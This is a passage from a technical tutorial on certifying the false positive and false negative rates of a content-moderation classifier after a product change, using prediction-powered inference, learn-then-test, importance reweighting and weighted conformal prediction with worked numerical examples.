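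A product change is another reason to take the low band seriously, because an old classifier is likely to give new kinds of harm low scores. It makes sense to form the bands with a different model from the one under test, as Wei and colleagues did, because a second model may give high scores to some of the harm that the first one misses.

### Combining machine labels with human ones

A language model can label messages far more cheaply than people can, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, uses a small human-labelled sample to correct the machine's average error. Write f for the machine's label and Y for the human's. With N messages that only the machine has labelled and n that both have, the estimate is

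(1/N) · Σ f + (1/n) · Σ (Y − f).

Suppose the developer wants to know what share of the 6,600 blocked messages were harmless. People label a random 400 of them, and the machine labels all 6,600. Among the 400, the machine labels 88% harmless and people label 87% harmless, so the machine overstates the share by one point. The machine labels 87% of the other 6,200 harmless, and subtracting that point gives a corrected estimate of 86%. A badly biased machine would need a larger correction, but the estimate would still be right on average.

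The developer can also multiply every f by a number λ. Setting λ to one gives the formula above, and setting it to zero removes the machine's labels from the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine's labels are biased.

How much this saves depends on how closely the machine's labels correlate with the human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for when machine labels are plentiful: if the correlation is ρ, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about ρ². The paper also gives formulas for computing ρ² from the machine's accuracy and the share of harmful messages, which show that the saving shrinks when harm is rare. Suppose a machine recognizes 90% of harmful messages and 99% of harmless ones. Among the blocked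 messages in the example, where about 14% are harmful, ρ² is about 0.8, so the developer needs about 80% fewer human labels. Across all traffic, where 0.1% are harmful, ρ² is only 0.07, because the machine flags about 10,000 harmless messages for every 900 harmful ones.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests that a machine labeller is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. By that standard, the example's machine labeller is excellent for measuring precision but nearly useless for finding missed harm in a random sample.

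*PPI++* (2023) reports that its version of the method, which chooses λ from the data, is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that it can be worse when human labels are scarce. The likely reason, according to *No Free Lunch* (2025), is that the same few human labels are used to estimate both the error rate and the quality of the machine's labels. The two findings are compatible because the favorable theory concerns large samples.

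*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends prediction-powered inference to true and false positive rates, with comment moderation as one motivating example. Its guarantee that the variance is no higher than with human labels alone is a large-sample result. Unlike the exact binomial bound, the method doesn't guarantee a failure probability of at most delta at a given sample size. If the sample contains only a few dozen mistakes, a developer should either state that the confidence level is approximate or use the human labels alone with the exact test.

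People must also label a random selection of messages, not just those that look interesting. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with several machine labellers that all failed on the same 8% of items. The error guarantee still held because it depends on the random human checks, not on the machines' accuracy. Some messages can be more likely to be selected than others, as long as the developer knows each message's probability of selection. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses a model to guide which items people label and still obtains valid intervals, in effect combining score-based sampling with prediction-powered inference.

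### When the labels are wrong

So far, we have assumed that the human labels are correct. When raters make mistakes, the developer certifies how often the classifier disagrees with them, which may be far from the classifier's real error rate.

The false positive rate is fairly robust to rater errors. If raters wrongly call 10% of the blocked harmful messages harmless, the rate in the million-message example rises only from 0.57% to 0.58%. The false negative rate is much more sensitive. If raters recognize every harmful message but mistakenly mark one harmless message in a thousand as harmful, they add 999 mislabelled messages to the 1,000 that are actually harmful. The classifier rightly let nearly all of those 999 through, but they now count as misses, so the measured false negative rate is 55% instead of 10%.

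That mistake at least makes the classifier look worse than it is. It is more dangerous for raters to miss the same harmful messages as the classifier, because the measured error rate is then too low. If raters fail to recognize half of the 100 harmful messages that the classifier missed, because the harm is subtle, the measured rate falls to about 5%.

Sampling by score band amplifies such errors, because one mislabelled message in the low band counts 475 times. Using simulations in a master's thesis, *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, Leipus (2026) found that targeted sampling can reduce variance substantially but can also introduce bias when the classifier's errors or thresholds are badly matched to the true share of harm.

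If the developer knows how often raters err, it can correct for their errors. Let a be the share of harmful messages that raters correctly mark as harmful, and b the share of harmless messages that they wrongly mark as harmful. If they mark a share q of all messages as harmful, the true share is (q − b)/(a − b). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same quantities to correct machine labels, combining a small set of trusted labels with a large set of machine ones. When harm is rare, the developer needs to know b extremely precisely. With a at 100% and q at 0.2%, the true share is 0.1% if b is 0.1%, but 0.05% if b is 0.15%.

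A senior reviewer should recheck the apparent mistakes, where the first rater and the classifier disagreed, and also a random sample of the cases where they agreed. Rechecking only the apparent mistakes pushes the measured error rate down, because it removes spurious mistakes but can never reveal a real one that the first rater overlooked.

Treating a language model's labels as human labels is worse. Arawjo's simulations show that it produces statistically significant results for effects that don't exist. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, this risk was highest when the model and the human raters agreed almost perfectly, so high agreement doesn't justify skipping the correction.

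### Choosing a new threshold

Fresh labels may show that the classifier's error rate is now too high. In the file-upload example, the threshold of 0.80 now blocks 1.2% of harmless messages. Raising the threshold would lower that rate, but picking whichever value looks good on the new sample would invalidate the confidence level. *Learn then Test* (2021) gives a procedure for choosing a threshold that keeps the confidence level valid. For each candidate threshold, the procedure tests the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and it certifies the threshold only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

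One option is to divide delta by the number of candidates. The alternative is to fix an order beforehand, test each threshold at the full delta and stop at the first failure. For false positives the natural order starts at the highest threshold, which blocks the least, and works down. Suppose the new sample contains 20,000 harmless messages, so that up to 176 false positives pass:

| Threshold | False positives | Result |
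|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 61 | Pass |
| 0.92 | 98 | Pass |
| 0.89 | 139 | Pass |
| 0.86 | 171 | Pass |
| 0.83 | 203 | Fail, so stop |
| 0.80 | 240 | Not tested |

The developer can deploy the threshold of 0.86. If it had divided delta by six instead, a threshold would have needed 166 or fewer false positives to pass, and the developer would have had to use 0.89, which lets more harmful content through.

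Five tests at 5% each still carry at most a 5% risk in total of certifying a bad threshold, meaning one whose true error rate is above the limit. To certify any bad threshold, the procedure has to get past the first bad one in the order, and that one passes its test with probability at most 5%, however long the list is. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses the same rule on a grid of 200 thresholds and notes that the error rate doesn't have to rise steadily along the list. The developer has to fix the order before seeing the certification labels, but can choose it using the old sample or some early rollout labels that it then sets aside.

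Raising the threshold increases the false negative rate, which may need its own certificate. The developer can give each error rate half of delta and look for a threshold that passes both tests. If no threshold passes both, either the sample is too small or the classifier isn't good enough for the new population, and only the second problem calls for retraining.

A general-purpose language model that classifies messages by answering "block" or "allow" has no threshold to adjust, so the developer changes its behavior by rewriting its prompt. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, adapt learn-then-test to this case. In the simpler of their two procedures, they write a fixed set of candidate prompts using separate training data, divide delta among them, and compute an exact binomial bound on each prompt's rate of missed attacks.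 From the prompts that pass, they choose the one that blocks the fewest harmless messages.

The certification no longer holds if a developer looks at the results, rewrites the prompt and tests it on the same messages, because the new prompt may suit those messages in particular. Jawad and colleagues' other procedure allows rewriting but limits how much information from the certification sample reaches the search for a better prompt. It first computes a bound from the training data and rejects the prompt if that bound is too high. Otherwise it checks the prompt on the certification sample. If the training bound is more conservative than the result of that check, the procedure reports only that the check succeeded. If not, it returns a rounded error rate and uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the search ends, and a developer who wants to keep rewriting needs new labels.

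## Reweighting old labelled data to bound the new error rate

If new labels are too expensive or privacy rules forbid collecting them, the developer still has the 20,000 harmless messages that people labelled before the launch. If the launch changed only how common each kind of message is, the developer can estimate the new error rate from these messages by giving more weight to kinds that have become more common and less to kinds that have become rarer. This requires knowing the mix of new messages, but not their labels. In the file-upload example, the developer only has to count short and long messages, which it can do without anyone reading them.

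The weights are harder to estimate when messages differ in more than length, and the estimates contain errors. For now, we assume that the developer knows the weights exactly.

### The reweighting identity

Write L for the loss on a message, which is 1 if the classifier makes the mistake in question and 0 if it doesn't. The average loss over a population is then its error rate. The importance weight of an input x is w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x). Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, derive the identity that connects the two populations. It comes from importance sampling, a technique for estimating an average over one distribution using draws from another. Summing over every combination of input x and label y,

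new error rate = Σ P_new(x) · P(y | x) · L(x, y)

= Σ P_old(x) · [P_new(x) / P_old(x)] · P(y | x) · L(x, y)

= the old-population average of w(x) · L(x, y).

The first line assumes covariate shift, because it uses the same P(y | x) for both populations. The second line assumes overlap, because it divides by P_old(x).

If overlap fails, the calculation still produces a number. In the earlier Thai example, the weighted estimate is about 0.5%, the bottom of the possible range, because Thai adds nothing to the old-population average. The only warning sign is that the weights average 0.9 over the old population instead of 1, because 10% of the new messages have no old counterpart.

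### The file-upload example

Take the population to be harmless messages only, so that the error rate is the false positive rate. Short messages fell from 98% of harmless messages to 80%, so each has a weight of 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. Long messages rose from 2% to 20%, so each has a weight of 10. Of the 20,000 old messages, the classifier blocked 98 short ones and 16 long ones. The weighted estimate is

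(98 × 0.816 + 16 × 10) / 20,000 = (80 + 160) / 20,000 = 1.2%.

The reweighted estimate matches the true new error rate, and the developer needed no new labels. But weighting by length alone is valid only if the new long messages resemble the old ones, and uploaded spreadsheets may not.

### How much the old labels are worth

Weighting makes the sample less informative, because a few messages now count for a great deal. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of unweighted examples that would give about the same precision:

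n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

In the example, the weights sum to 20,000 and their squares sum to about 53,000, so the effective sample size is about 7,500. Formal guarantees also depend on the sum of squared weights. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026), for example, it determines the width of the bound under covariate shift. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves that some loss of precision on this scale is unavoidable. For any rule that sets a threshold from the old data, there are score distributions on which the rule can do no better, up to a constant factor.

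The figure of 7,500 is still too optimistic here, because precision also depends on where the mistakes are. Pournaderi gives the variance of a single weighted loss as

Var(w · L) = (new-population average of w · L) − (new error rate)².

In the example this is 0.20 × 0.04 × 10 + 0.80 × 0.005 × 0.82 − 0.012², or about 0.083. The variance for a freshly labelled message would be 0.012 × 0.988, or about 0.012, which is about a seventh as large. The 20,000 old labels are therefore worth only about 2,850 new ones for this purpose. The estimate of 7,500 would be about right if the classifier blocked short and long messages equally often, but it makes most of its mistakes on the messages with the largest weights.

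About 96% of the estimate's variance comes from the 400 long messages. The classifier blocked 16 of them, but it could easily have blocked 12 or 20 by chance, and the estimate would then have been 1.0% or 1.4%. Labelling another 20,000 short messages would hardly reduce the variance. If the old logs contain more long messages, labelling 1,600 of those would roughly halve the standard error, provided the developer adjusts the weights for the oversampling.

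### Why a false positive rate needs extra care

The weights above compare harmless messages after the launch with harmless messages before it. A developer usually can't compute these weights, because nobody has labelled the new messages as harmful or harmless. The developer can only compare all new traffic with all old traffic, which may give different weights.

Suppose that one long document in five is harmful, both before and after the change, and no short message is. If long documents still rise from 2% to 20% of harmless traffic, they rise from about 2.5% to 23.8% of all traffic. The weights calculated from all traffic are then 9.57 for long documents and 0.78 for short messages, instead of 10 and 0.82. If the developer applies them to the 20,000 harmless messages, the estimate is 1.15% instead of 1.2%.

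The error is small here, but it makes the classifier look better than it is, and it grows as the harmful share of traffic rises. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, give the general relation. Among harmless inputs, the correct weight is

w(x) · P_old(harmless) / P_new(harmless).

In the example, the harmless share fell from 99.5% to 95.2%, so the weights for all traffic are 0.957 times what they should be. The developer can correct the estimate by dividing it by the average weight of the harmless messages, which is also 0.957. But the result is a ratio of two uncertain averages, and the usual tests bound a single average.

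#### The transformed loss

Almeida and colleagues solve this by changing the loss. Let A be the group in which the error rate is measured, here the harmless messages, and let alpha be the limit. Each message gets the loss

L′ = w · L if the message is in A, and L′ = w · alpha if it is not.

A harmful message is thus treated as if its error rate were exactly alpha, so it pulls the average neither above nor below the limit. The test has to reject the claim that the new error rate within A is above alpha, and the proof starts from that claim. Here 1_A equals 1 when the message is in A and 0 otherwise, and E denotes an average.

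1. The claim is E_new[L | A] > alpha.
2. Multiply both sides by the new share of messages in A. This gives E_new[L · 1_A] > alpha · P_new(A).
3. Replace P_new(A) with 1 − P_new(not A) and move the second term to the left. This gives E_new[L · 1_A + alpha · 1_notA] > alpha.
4. Apply the reweighting identity to the left side. This gives E_old[L′] > alpha.

Each line is true exactly when the one before it is, so a test that wrongly rejects the last claim with probability at most delta also wrongly rejects the first with probability at most delta. In the example, the average of L′ is 95.2% × 1.2% + 4.8% × 1%, or about 1.19%. This is above 1%, as it should be, because the false positive rate is also above 1%.

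The same method works for other error measures. For the false negative rate, A is the set of harmful messages and L is 1 when the classifier lets a message through. For one minus precision, A is the set of blocked messages and L is 1 when a message is harmless.

When A is rare, as it is for false negatives, nearly every message gets the filler loss w · alpha, and the variation in w adds noise unrelated to the classifier. Subtracting w · alpha from every loss removes the filler. The developer then tests whether the old-population average of w · (L − alpha) · 1_A is above zero, which is an equivalent question. This form needs labelled examples only from A, so a sample of harmless messages is enough to test the false positive rate. The test also still works if all the weights are wrong by the same factor, because that can't change whether the average is above zero.

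### From a weighted estimate to a certificate

The 1.2% estimate still needs a bound, but the exact binomial bound doesn't apply to weighted losses because they are no longer all 0 or 1. In the example, a blocked long message counts as 10 and a blocked short one as 0.82.

The crudest solution is to multiply the old bound by the largest weight. No message has become more than 10 times as common, so the new false positive rate can't be more than 10 times the old one, and the old bound of 0.67% becomes 6.7%. This new bound is valid but of little use, because it treats every blocked message as if it were long.

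#### Rejection sampling

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) discards old messages at random so that the remainder looks like a sample from the new population.

1. Find B, an upper limit on the weights. Here it is 10.
2. For each old message, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and keep the message if the number is at most w/B. Every long message stays, and each short one stays with probability 0.082.
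3. About 400 long and 1,600 short messages remain, which is the new mix of 20% and 80%. The expected number is n/B, here 2,000.
4. Count the mistakes among the remaining messages and compute the exact binomial bound.

An old message of kind x enters the reduced sample with probability P_old(x) · w(x)/B, which equals P_new(x)/B. Since B is the same for every kind, the kinds appear in their new proportions. Each message keeps its label, which under covariate shift is the label a new message of that kind would have had. The method also handles false positive rates without the transformed loss, because the developer can filter a labelled sample of all traffic and then count mistakes among the harmless messages that remain.

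On average, the reduced sample contains 24 false positives in 2,000 messages, which gives a bound of about 1.7%. But the result depends on the random draw. From the same old data, one analyst might get 21 false positives, for a bound of about 1.5%, and another might get 27, for a bound of about 1.9%. The guarantee from Park and colleagues allows for this randomness within delta, but only if the developer draws once. A developer who repeats the draw until the classifier passes no longer has 95% confidence, so an outsider needs to know how the random numbers were fixed in advance.

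Park and colleagues tested the method on DomainNet, which has images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, such as photographs and sketches. Their classifier gives a set of possible labels for each image, and it makes an error if the set omits the right one. The error rate was supposed to be at most 10%. When they calibrated on all six styles and then tested on sketches, ignoring the shift gave an average error rate of 14.2%. Rejection sampling gave 9.7%, with an average of 28 labels per set. The crude method of allowing for the largest weight everywhere gave 2.0%, but its sets averaged 142 labels, which makes them almost useless.

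#### Weighted learn-then-test

Almeida and colleagues keep every old message and use a test that works for any loss between 0 and 1. The test comes from research on testing by betting. A gambler bets that the error rate is below the limit, and a large enough win counts as evidence that it is. For a single threshold, the test works as follows.

1. Multiply each loss by its weight and divide by B, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Divide the limit by B as well. For a 2% limit in the example, the scaled limit is 0.002. A blocked long message has a scaled loss of 1, a blocked short one 0.082, and any other message 0.
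2. Start with a capital of 1 and take the messages in random order.
3. Before looking at each message, choose a stake ν between 0 and 1, using only the earlier messages.
4. Multiply the capital by 1 − ν · (scaled loss − scaled limit).
5. If the capital ever reaches 1/delta, which is 20 at 95% confidence, the classifier passes.

If the true error rate is above the limit, the average scaled loss is above the scaled limit, so every bet loses money on average. A gambler making only such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning a capital of 1 into 20, so the chance of certifying a bad classifier is at most 5%. The p-value (the smallest delta at which the classifier would pass) is one divided by the highest capital reached.

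With a constant stake of 0.5 and a limit of 2%, each message that the classifier lets through raises the capital by 0.1%. Each blocked short message lowers it by about 4%, and each blocked long one nearly halves it. After all 20,000 messages the capital is about 126, so the developer can certify 2%. The lowest limit that passes at the end of the sequence is about 1.8%. Almeida and colleagues vary the stake according to the formula

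ν = min{1, √(2 ln(1/delta) / (n · σ²))},

where σ² is the variance of the losses so far, so the gambler bets more when the losses vary little.

The order of the examples matters when the stake varies or the test stops early. If the developer processed all the short messages first, the capital could reach 20 before a long one appeared, and the classifier would pass based only on easy cases. Almeida and colleagues recommend shuffling the data many times and averaging the capital across the shuffles. To choose a threshold, they test the candidates in a fixed order, as in ordinary learn-then-test.

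#### Which one gives the tighter limit

These are the 95% upper limits on the false positive rate in the file-upload example, with the threshold still at 0.80:

| Method | Labels used | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old bound times the largest weight | 20,000 old | 6.7% |
| Rejection sampling, typical draw | About 2,000 of the old | 1.7% |
| Betting test, constant stake of 0.5 | 20,000 old | 1.8% |
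| Separate exact bounds for short and long, then combined | 20,000 old | 1.8% |
| Exact bound on a fresh sample with 240 false positives | 20,000 new | 1.3% |

None of them supports the 1% limit, which is the right answer, because the true rate is 1.2%.

Rejection sampling does well despite discarding 90% of the data because it discards only short messages, which contributed almost none of the uncertainty. It can then also use the exact binomial bound, which is tighter than the betting test. The method in the fourth row divides delta equally between the two groups. It is simple and involves no random draw, so a developer with only a few groups may prefer it.

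To restore the 1% limit, the developer has to raise the threshold, and the smaller sample left after rejection sampling means raising it further, which makes the classifier less useful. At most 12 of the 2,000 remaining messages (0.6%) may be false positives, while a fresh sample of 20,000 allows 176 (0.88%). At the error rates in the earlier table of thresholds, the developer would expect about 10 false positives among the 2,000 messages at a threshold of 0.92 and 14 at 0.89, so it would probably have to use 0.92. Fresh labels allowed a threshold of 0.86, which catches more harmful content.

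Rejection sampling does much worse when the largest weight belongs to a very small group. Pournaderi gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the old population and about 1% of the new one. Its weight is 21, so rejection sampling keeps only about 5% of the data, although 99% of the population has barely changed. Weighting the same data instead gives an effective sample size of 83% of the original.

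Weighted learn-then-test doesn't automatically do better in such cases. Pournaderi tried two versions that use standard concentration inequalities instead of betting. In his tests with rare large weights, one version was more conservative than rejection sampling whenever both gave a usable answer. The other gave no usable answer in 14 of 24 settings. He didn't test the betting version, which Almeida and colleagues found to be the least conservative of the three. The method that beat ordinary rejection sampling in his tests was a weighted quantile from conformal prediction.

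Another option is to cap the largest weights, which gives up some accuracy in return for keeping more data. In the subgroup example, Pournaderi calculates that a cap of 1 could bias the error rate by up to one percentage point. A developer with a 5% limit can allow for this by testing against 4%, but one with a 1% limit would have to test against 0%. Capping is even less useful for file uploads. A cap of 5 on the weight of long messages would lower their share of the reweighted population from 20% to about 11%, so the error rate could be biased by up to about nine points.

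Both procedures need a valid upper limit, B, on the weights, and the largest weight in the sample may be too low. Setting B too high is safe, but the betting test became steadily more conservative as Almeida and colleagues raised B to as much as three times the largest weight in their sample.

### Experiments on bank fraud and images

Almeida and colleagues tested weighting on a fraud detector, which, like a content classifier, blocks what scores above a threshold and sometimes blocks legitimate customers. They divided a public bank-fraud dataset into three domains by the client's credit risk (low, medium and high). They treated each domain in turn as the new population and the other two as the old one. They set a 5% limit on the false positive rate at 95% confidence and repeated the calibration 1,000 times on different subsamples of the old data. They counted the limit as met if the false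 positive rate stayed below 5% in 95% of runs.

When the high-risk domain was new, ignoring the shift produced a false positive rate of about twice the intended level. In the other two domains the rate was well below 5%, so the detector missed more fraud than it had to.

Both weighting methods kept the rate within the 5% limit except in the medium-risk domain, where it exceeded the limit by about a quarter of a percentage point, probably because the researchers had to estimate the weights. The betting test missed less fraud on average than rejection sampling in all three domains.

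This is good evidence that the mathematics works in practice when its assumptions hold. It is weak evidence of how often they hold, because the researchers ensured that they did by assigning records to domains using only the credit-risk score, never the fraud label. The domains therefore differed only by covariate shift, which no product launch can guarantee.

Their second experiment, on DomainNet, had no such protection. It set a 10% limit on the share of images whose label set omits the right answer. The old population contained all six image styles, and each new population contained only one. After weighting, the error rate stayed within the limit for photographs and quick doodles but exceeded it for clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches. For those four styles, weighting still brought the error rate closer to 10% than ignoring the shift did.

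Almeida and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption did not hold. They computed the weights from the model's predicted class scores because full images have too many dimensions for stable estimates. The method then requires two images with the same scores to be equally likely to have a given label, whatever their style. If the model is overconfident about sketches but not photographs, a sketch is less likely to belong to the predicted class than a photograph with the same scores. Weighting then controls the error rate on a hypothetical population that has the new inputs but the old relation between inputs and labels. A content classifier would have the same problem if the developer weighted messages by score alone and uploaded contracts with a score of 0.85 were more often harmless than pasted texts with that score.

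Park and colleagues' results on the same images look better, with average error rates below 10% for every style after rejection sampling. But they required 99.999% confidence instead of 95%, which leaves a wider margin, and they computed the weights differently. A wider margin can hide a failed assumption. In the DomainNet experiment, the betting test gave smaller label sets than rejection sampling but exceeded the limit by more, because it left less margin to absorb the error. If covariate shift fails, a more efficient method or a larger old sample only brings the bound closer to an incorrect error rate.

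## Weighted conformal prediction

The methods so far bound the error rate of a given threshold, whereas conformal prediction computes a threshold that meets a given limit on the error rate. The weighted version does this for the new population using old labels and importance weights. We again assume the developer knows the weights exactly.

### Setting a threshold by rank

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the general procedure for split conformal prediction. The developer trains a model on one part of the data and keeps the other part for calibration. A conformal score measures how badly a candidate label fits an input. The developer sorts the n calibration scores and picks the one at position (1 − alpha)(n + 1), rounded up. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most that value. The set omits the correct label with probability at most alpha, however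 bad the model is, though a bad model produces large, uninformative sets.

For a content classifier, the candidate label is "harmless" and the conformal score is the classifier's score. The developer calibrates on harmless messages and blocks a new message when its prediction set excludes "harmless". The chance of omitting the correct label is then the chance of blocking a harmless message, so alpha limits the expected false positive rate.

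In an example with ten harmless messages from the old population, eight are short, with scores of .05, .10, .15, .20, .30, .35, .45 and .60, and two are long, with scores of .55 and .80. With alpha at 0.25, the threshold's position among the sorted scores is 0.75 × 11 = 8.25, which rounds up to 9. The ninth-lowest score is .60, so the classifier blocks every message that scores above .60.

This works because a new harmless message from the same population brings the total to eleven, and its rank among the eleven is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 11. The classifier blocks it only if it ranks tenth or eleventh, which has a probability of 2/11, or 18%. If the developer had used the eighth-lowest score instead, the probability would have been 3/11, or 27%, which is over the limit.

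Suppose a product change raises the share of harmless messages that are long from 20% to 60%. In the sample, the threshold of .60 blocks one of the two long messages and none of the short ones, so the estimated false positive rate rises from 10% to 30%.

### The weighted quantile

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, replace the count of messages with a sum of weights. For a new message x, each calibration message xᵢ gets the share

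pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)],

and the new message gets the share w(x) divided by the same total. The developer places each pᵢ at the score of message i and places the new message's share at infinity. The threshold is the lowest score at which the running total of shares reaches 1 − alpha. If the calibration messages don't reach it, the threshold is infinite.

In the example, a short message has a weight of 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 and a long one has a weight of 0.60/0.20 = 3. The calibration weights add up to 10, with 7 on scores at or below .60 and all 10 on scores at or below .80. Adding the weight of a long test message brings the total to 13, and 75% of 13 is 9.75, so the threshold is .80. For a short test message, the total is 10.5, and 75% of that is 7.875, so the threshold is also .80.

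| Alpha | Unweighted threshold | Weighted, short test message | Weighted, long test message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | .60 | .80 | .80 |
| 0.20 | .60 | .80 | Infinite |

With alpha at 0.20, the running total for a long test message must reach 10.4, but the calibration messages add up to only 10. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the classifier never blocks a long message. The false positive guarantee holds, but every harmful long message gets through.

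The new message's own weight causes this. It makes up 3/13, or 23%, of the total, and it represents the possibility that the new message scores higher than anything in the calibration sample. With only two long messages to learn from, the developer can't rule that out at the 20% level. This weight hardly matters in a large sample. In the file-upload example, a long message has a weight of 10 out of a total of 20,010, or 0.05%. At a 1% limit, the threshold would become infinite only for messages of a kind that had become more than about 200 times as common.

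To see why the weights restore the guarantee, suppose you see the ten calibration messages and the new one shuffled together, without knowing which is new. If the population hadn't changed, each would be equally likely to be the new one. Under the shift, each message's chance of being new is proportional to its weight, so any given long message is six times as likely to be new as any given short one. The new message's score is then a random draw from the eleven scores with those probabilities, so it exceeds their weighted (1 − alpha)-quantile with probability at most alpha. Setting the new message's score to infinity when computing the quantile doesn't alter the decision, because raising a score that is already above a quantile doesn't change the quantile.

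Each weight is divided by the total, so multiplying all the weights by the same constant doesn't change the threshold. The developer can therefore use weights computed from all traffic, which differ from the correct weights for harmless messages only by a constant factor.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, using intervals that should contain the true noise level 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary intervals contained it 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% of the time after the researchers resampled the test data to create one. Weighted intervals contained it 90.8% of the time on the shifted data. The test confirms the theorem, but because the researchers created the shift and used the exact weights, it doesn't show that a developer could find the right weights for real traffic.

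### Block, allow or refer to a human

So far the developer has used only the label "harmless". A second calibration sample, of harmful messages, gives a lower threshold in the same way. The developer ranks the harmful scores from the bottom and places the new message's own weight below all of them. The label "harmful" stays in the prediction set if the score is at or above the lower threshold, and "harmless" stays if the score is at or below the upper one. If only one label remains, the system blocks or allows the message automatically. If both remain, a human decides. (If the lower threshold is above the upper one, scores between them fit neither label, and the developer can refer those messages too.)

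In the earlier example of a million messages, with thresholds at 0.20 and 0.80, the system automatically allows 2% of harmful messages instead of 10%, and it still automatically blocks 0.57% of harmless ones. But reviewers have to read 43,400 messages to find 80 harmful ones. Conformal prediction doesn't limit this workload or account for reviewers' mistakes.

The lower threshold also needs enough harmful examples. Without any shift, a 2% limit requires at least 49. With fewer, the lower threshold is minus infinity, and the system refers every message it doesn't block.

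These limits don't control precision. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) distinguish an overall measure, the expected error spread over all cases, from a per-action measure, the expected error per case on which the system acts. For automatic blocking in this example, the overall measure is 0.57% and the per-action measure is 86%. They recommend the overall measure when there is a fixed budget for errors, and the per-action measure when every automated action should be low-risk. By the per-action measure, this classifier shouldn't block anything without review.

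### Why the guarantee holds only on average

Weighted conformal prediction gives a marginal guarantee, like the basic version, so the threshold that the developer deploys can have a true error rate above alpha. In one simulation by Pournaderi, 53% of calibration samples gave a threshold with an error rate above alpha when there was no shift, and between 48% and 50% did under covariate shift with correct weights.

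Weighting therefore doesn't make a bad threshold much more likely, but it can make the error rate miss the limit by more. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, found this on four public datasets, where the share of correct intervals varied more between calibration samples after weighting. For large samples, Pournaderi gives the variance of the true error rate as

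[alpha² · K + (1 − 2 · alpha) · M] / n,

where K is the average weight in the new population and M is the average there of the weight times an indicator of whether the threshold is exceeded. In the file-upload example, the developer would have to raise the threshold from 0.80 to just above 0.83 to bring the rate down to 1%. If this lowers the rates for short and long messages in proportion, M is about 0.069, and the standard deviation of the true false positive rate is about 0.18 percentage points. With 20,000 fresh labels it would be 0.07 points. A developer using weighted conformal prediction could thus easily deploy a threshold with a true rate of 1.2%, which is what the threshold of 0.80 had before the correction.

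The guarantee also averages over messages, so a 1% limit on the whole population permits a rate of 0.5% on short messages and 3% on long ones. Pournaderi and Xiang cite proofs that, without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual input when inputs vary continuously.

### Pournaderi's high-confidence version

To turn the weighted threshold into a certificate, the developer needs a bound on how far the classifier's true error rate can exceed alpha. Pournaderi and Xiang derived such a bound, but it contains an unknown constant. Even if that constant were zero, the allowance in the file-upload example would be about 21 percentage points, which is too large to certify a 1% limit.

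In his September 2026 preprint, Pournaderi found a simpler argument with no unknown constant. The developer computes the weighted quantile at level 1 − alpha + γ instead of 1 − alpha, where γ is a small safety margin. The developer also leaves out the new message's weight, so the same threshold applies to every message.

1. Let q be the threshold at which the true false positive rate on the new population is exactly alpha. Nobody knows q, but it is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the calibration sample.
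2. If the deployed threshold has a false positive rate above alpha, it must lie below q.
3. At least a share 1 − alpha + γ of the calibration weight lies at or below the deployed threshold. At least that share therefore lies below q.
4. Give each calibration message the value U = w · (alpha − γ) if its score is below q, and U = −w · (1 − alpha + γ) if it isn't. Step 3 is the same as saying that the average of U is at least zero.
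5. By the reweighting identity, the expected value of U is (1 − alpha) − (1 − alpha + γ) = −γ.
6. A bad threshold therefore requires an average of n independent values to exceed its expected value by at least γ. A concentration inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray, bounds the probability of this. The developer chooses γ so that the bound equals delta.

Because q is fixed, a single inequality is enough. The older proof had to control the estimation error at every possible threshold at once.

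#### Why the largest weight matters less

The size of γ depends mainly on the variance of U. Messages below q contribute little to it, because their weights are multiplied by a number smaller than alpha. Nearly all the variance comes from harmless messages at or above q, and these make up only a share alpha of the new population. At worst, they are the messages with the largest weights. Pournaderi therefore bounds the variance using T, the average weight among the share alpha of the new population whose weights are largest:

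σ² = alpha² · K + (1 − 2 · alpha) · alpha · T.

For large samples, γ is then roughly √(2 ln(1/delta) · σ² / n). The maximum weight appears only in smaller terms.

In his subgroup example, the subgroup makes up about 1% of the new population, its weight is 21 and the limit is 5%. Even if every member of the subgroup exceeded the threshold, they would account for about a fifth of the 5%, and the rest would have weights near 1. The tail average T is therefore 5.2, and σ² is about a quarter of what it would be if every weight in the tail were 21. With 5,000 calibration inputs and 95% confidence, his formula gives a γ of 1.7 percentage points, so up to 3.3% of the calibration weight may lie above the threshold. Using only the maximum weight would allow 1.4%.

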